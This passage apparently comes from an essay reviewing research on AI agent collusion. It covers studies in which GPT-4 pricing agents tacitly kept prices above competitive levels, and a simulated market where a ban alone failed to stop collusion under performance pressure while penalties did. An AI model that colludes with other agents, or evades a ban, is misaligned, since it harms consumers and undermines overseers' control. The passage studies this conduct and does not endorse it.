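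In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning algorithms could learn to charge more than the competitive price. Rose and colleagues note that Fish and colleagues found the same in 2024 with language-model agents running on GPT-4, although nobody had told the agents to collude. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions made a large difference to how high the prices went.

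Unlike the agents in the Hugging Face incident, these agents had separate aims, but those aims came entirely from their instructions. They were told to make money, and charging a high price is one way to do that. Nobody threatened them with a penalty or offered either one a reward for reporting the other. GPT-4 is also several generations old. The experiments show that two agents can sustain a tacit understanding that harms a third party, but they don't show that it would survive a defender's attempt to break it.

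Syrnikov and colleagues came closer to testing that in 2026, with language models competing in a simulated market. According to Rose and colleagues, a ban alone didn't prevent collusion when the agents were under pressure to get good results, but collusion fell sharply once evidence of coordination led to penalties. This fits the idea of deterrence, though the penalties existed only inside the simulation. The agents may have complied because they expected to lose money otherwise, or because the penalties made it clearer what the researchers wanted.

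Some of the simulated markets paired models from different developers, which is still unusual. Payne's simulated nuclear crises also did, but there the models were enemies and had no defender to unite against.
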